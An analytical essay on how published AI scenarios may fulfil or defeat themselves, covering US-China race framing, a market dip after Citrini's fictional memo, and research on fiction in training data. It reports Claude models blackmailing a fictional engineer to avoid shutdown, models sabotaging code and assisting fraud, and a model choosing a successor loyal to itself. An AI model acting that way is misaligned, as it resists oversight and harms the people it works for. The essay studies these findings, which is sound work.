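A forecast about people can change what they do. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton used the term self-fulfilling prophecy for a false belief that leads people to make it true. In his example, a sound bank fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is failing and withdraw their money. A self-defeating prophecy leads people who believe it to act in ways that stop it from coming true.

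A scenario rarely does either completely, so it helps to compare two probabilities:

effect of publishing = P(outcome if published) − P(outcome if not published)

A story can raise or lower the probability of what it describes, and a warning is meant to lower it. If *AI 2027* cut the chance of an AI takeover from 30 to 28 per cent (invented numbers), it would be a very successful warning, even though a takeover could still happen. But nobody can observe the probability both with and without the story, and if the disaster never happens, that doesn't show whether the warning prevented it or was wrong.

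The same story can also make what it describes both less likely and more likely, because readers respond to it differently. After reading *AI 2027*, a researcher may be determined to keep AI reasoning in English, while an official may be determined to beat China.

### The race with China

Ngo criticizes *Plan A* for mixing forecast with recommendation, and for making racing look like the default and restraint look naive. The scenario assumes that the United States and China don't trust each other, and mentions only in passing that they might start with domestic rules. Ngo also repeats the researcher Katja Grace's point that the word "race" already implies that whoever is ahead is winning.

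He expects the American and Chinese governments to have strong domestic reasons for caution well before superintelligence. Republicans fear that AI companies will censor them, Democrats fear the power of entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk, and China's leaders care deeply about stability. Even at the height of the Cold War, he argues, Americans were preoccupied with conflicts at home, and the United States raced hardest in the fairly isolated field of space travel. A story that treats an AI race as inevitable could therefore help start a race that both countries might have avoided.

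Whether it could do so depends on what each government stands to gain. Suppose a government scores the possible results like this, again with invented numbers:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We slow down** | 10 | 0 |
| **We race** | 6 | 4 |

If p is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 10p and racing is worth 6p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 2p. Slowing down is better whenever p is above 50 per cent, so a story that lowered an official's estimate of p from 60 to 45 per cent would change the decision. If officials in the other country read it too, both countries would race, and each would think the story had been right about the other.

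But if racing against a slower rival were worth 12 instead of 6, racing would be better at every value of p, and no story could make things worse. Ngo's criticism applies only if the real situation is closer to the table, where both countries do best by slowing down together.

Ngo compares the authors' mistake to one made by John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who, by his wife's and daughter's accounts, favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. In Ngo's view, von Neumann trusted an abstract model of the conflict, overlooked the many practical constraints on both countries, and helped make peaceful coexistence look impossible. The United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless managed to avoid a nuclear war.

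The analogy shows that a brilliant strategist can mistake a model for the world. It is weaker evidence that such a mistake brings about what it predicts, because America didn't attack. The two countries also did race, building tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. RAND's scenarios of surprise attack are a better precedent for Ngo's argument, because planning for them made an accidental war more likely.

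In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz replies that most people would dismiss a scenario with Ngo's framing as unrealistic. For years he has disliked talk of a race, but he agrees with Larsen that people already think and talk this way, especially in Washington. Another critic he cites makes the opposite complaint, that *Plan A* doesn't take American hostility to China seriously enough.

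Even if officials already believed in a race before reading scenarios, the scenarios could make them surer of it. Vance had read *AI 2027* before he said that China might not agree to pause, although he could have heard that argument from almost anyone in Washington. In the pilot study with 42 LessWrong readers, imagining a crisis seemed to raise their estimates of cooperation, which hints at the reverse effect. Ngo has identified a real danger, but I don't see good evidence that it has happened yet.

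### A memo from June 2028

Share prices react to news within hours, so they should offer clearer evidence. On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written as if in June 2028. In the story, AI replaces office workers, who then spend less, and software companies default on their loans. AI agents find ways around card companies' fees. According to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*, American unemployment reaches 10.2 per cent in the scenario, and the S&P 500 share index falls 38 per cent from its peak.

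The next day, the real S&P 500 fell 1 per cent and the Dow Jones fell 1.7 per cent. Bloomberg's *Software, Payment Shares Sink After Citrini Post on AI Risks* reported that DoorDash, American Express and the investment firms KKR and Blackstone, all named by Citrini, fell by more than 8 per cent during the day. Citrini had labelled the piece "a scenario, not a prediction", but a market strategist told Bloomberg that "a literal work of fiction" had sent the market into a tailspin.

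A lot else was happening. On Saturday, President Trump had raised a planned tariff on imports from 10 to 15 per cent. Choe (2026), in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, blamed the tariff and fears of AI competition for the falls without mentioning Citrini. Choe's report and Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* give these closing figures and explanations:

| Company | Fall at the close | Explanation given that day |
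|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.1% | A new Anthropic tool for modernising COBOL, an old programming language |
| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | An Anthropic tool that finds security flaws |
| KKR | 8.9% | Weak software companies, after a rival limited withdrawals |
| Capital One | 8.8% | Fear that AI would reduce spending by high earners |
| American Express | 7.2% | The same fear about spending |
| United Airlines | 5.2% | A snowstorm |

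The Dow's 821-point loss is misleading because IBM accounts for roughly 200 of those points. The index is based on share prices, so a one-dollar fall in any member's shares lowers it by about six points, and IBM fell by almost $34.

For weeks before Citrini's essay, investors had also been selling shares in companies that AI was likely to hurt. Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, reported that the S&P 500 fell 1.6 per cent on 12 February, more than it did after the essay. Fortune (2026) reported that the market had recovered the week's losses by the Wednesday after the essay.

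Economists usually estimate the effect of news on a share like this:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

If American Express normally moves in line with the market, investors would have expected it to fall by about 1 per cent that Monday, so the abnormal fall was about 6 per cent. But that 6 per cent includes the effect of everything else investors learned about the company or its industry over the weekend. This was also a volatile period, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025) warn in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* that such estimates are especially unreliable at those times.

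Citrini's essay probably pushed down the share prices of DoorDash and the card companies. It had attacked their businesses directly, and DoorDash's co-founder responded to it publicly. The essay is much less likely to have caused most of the market's fall. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) is suitably careful, suggesting only that this may have been the first dip "partly caused" by self-published fiction.

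A bad day for shares is also not the crisis that Citrini described. The story would fulfil itself only if the selling caused layoffs or defaults, perhaps by making lenders refuse to renew software companies' loans. It could instead defeat itself if investors who read it got rid of risky loans early and made a later crash milder. Markets also have some protection against a bad story, because other investors can profit by correcting it. A large trading firm published a rebuttal within four days, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*.

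In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman compares the reaction to Citrini with the reaction to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened some listeners despite announcements that it was a drama. Some historians think newspapers greatly exaggerated the 1938 panic, and reporters may also have given Citrini too much credit.

Investors can accept a disclaimer and still act on the story, though. Suppose an investor thinks a crisis has a 2 per cent chance of happening and would halve the value of a share. If the story raises that estimate to 5 per cent, the expected loss rises from 1 per cent to 2.5 per cent, so the share is worth about 1.5 per cent less. The investor can sell while agreeing with Citrini that the crisis probably won't happen. A disclaimer makes the author's claim clear but can't stop readers from learning about a risk they had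 overlooked. The case doesn't show that disclaimers are useless, because nobody knows how far the shares would have fallen without one.

### Stories as training data

Scenarios and novels about AI also end up in the text that companies use to train AI. When a developer tells a language model that it is an AI assistant, the model may behave like the AIs in that text. If those AIs usually deceive people, the model may do the same. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

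Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four small language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). The models differed only in what they learned about AI. For two of them, the researchers added AI-written documents, about 1 per cent of the training data, in which AIs face high-stakes choices and behave well or badly.

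The researchers then gave the models 4,174 dilemmas, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. They based one on the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 designs its successor, and asked whether the model would make its own successor loyal to its developers' goals or to itself. The added documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the questions. The rest tested whether the models had learned anything more general:

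| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a very large effect, which carried over to new situations. Removing discussion of AI also helped, which suggests that what people already write about AI does some harm. Adding more bad examples made only a small difference, and none in new situations. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned option half the time, so the 45 and 51 per cent may partly reflect models that didn't understand the questions well. Training is also expensive, and the team couldn't repeat each run to see how much the results varied by chance.

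Companies train their models further before releasing them, so Tice and colleagues did the same. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned option 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model that had learned from good examples. The model with extra bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one after the further training. The researchers suggest that seeing more bad behaviour early on may make it easier to correct later, but bad examples added near the end of the initial training had a lasting effect.

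These experiments are only weak evidence against publishing a single frightening scenario. The added documents totalled more than 5 billion tokens. A scenario of 75,000 words has about 100,000 tokens, so matching them would take more than 50,000 such scenarios. A famous story could have more influence than its length suggests, but only if a great many people quoted, summarised and argued about it.

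Hopeful fiction may not be a good remedy either. Tice and colleagues also tried training models on thousands of old stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These helped far less than the short documents. This may be because the stories were mostly plot and scenery, or because the documents were much more like the test questions.

### Did science fiction teach Claude to blackmail?

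In tests in 2025, Anthropic's Claude models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that this happened largely because the company's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, while the tests had Claude act on its own. They think Claude therefore treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AIs, "most likely" from science fiction. In one of the tests, a Claude model behaved worse when the AI it was playing was not named Claude.

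The Anthropic team then trained models on new stories about admirable AIs. This made the models behave better in these tests, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. A larger collection, which also included documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

The headline of Leistner (2026), *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, goes further than the research. Anthropic didn't retrain Claude without science fiction to see whether the blackmail stopped. Good stories could also help even if bad ones had done no harm, so an improvement from good stories wouldn't show that bad ones caused the blackmail.

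Anthropic got better results than it did with stories from a small set of conversations in which Claude advises people facing ethical dilemmas. These cut misaligned behaviour across three tests from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. A July follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), still found leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in experiments.

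The kind of character in a story may matter as much as how the story ends. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment that trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice, none of which contained an AI. In 100 of the stories, a helpful adviser starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite users.

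In further experiments, models copied habits more often from characters who resembled an AI assistant. When helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, the model picked up the helpful characters' habit about 50 per cent of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10 per cent of the time. If this also applies to the much larger and more varied text that companies train on, a raging robot may be a less harmful example than a polite, expert assistant who turns on people when they mistreat it. That would be awkward for serious scenario writers, who try to avoid raging robots. But the experiments trained models on thousands of similar stories at once, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a single story.

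Fiction might also affect AI by changing what its users expect. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* describes MIT Media Lab research in which people who expected a chatbot to be manipulative set off a hostile exchange that seemed to prove them right.

### What an author could do

An author with a useful warning should usually publish it. The possible harm from one more story about misaligned AI looks small, and AI companies can counter it much more easily than authors can, by adding billions of tokens of good examples to their training data. The harm from frightening officials or investors is harder to estimate, but an author can reduce it by changing how the story presents the danger.

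A rough probability would help investors more than a statement that the story isn't a prediction. A reader who already gives a crisis a 5 per cent chance has no reason to sell after learning that the writer gives it 3. A writer addressing officials can keep the rivalry with China but show who decides to race, what they believe about the other side, and what might have changed their minds. A second branch could have one government slow down because its own voters demand it. That would answer much of Ngo's criticism without assuming that the two countries trust each other.

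Adding good outcomes is more complicated. Many of the documents that worked for Tice and colleagues showed an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it. A novelist can easily write such a scene, but a forecaster who expects AI to be misaligned would make the forecast less honest by adding one to influence future models. A better option is to publish a separate, short description of how a trustworthy AI would behave in the same situation, which is also closer to the kind of text that worked best in the experiments.

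An author could instead keep the story out of training data, for example by including a unique string that lets developers find and remove it. This works only if developers cooperate and nobody copies the story without the string. It may also make little difference, because in experiments by Tice and colleagues, removing text about AI helped much less than adding good examples, and doing both worked about as well as only adding them. Removal makes more sense for technical details that a misaligned model could use. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help the model work out when someone is watching. A scenario writer can say that inspectors caught Agent-4 lying and leave the exact method out of the public version.
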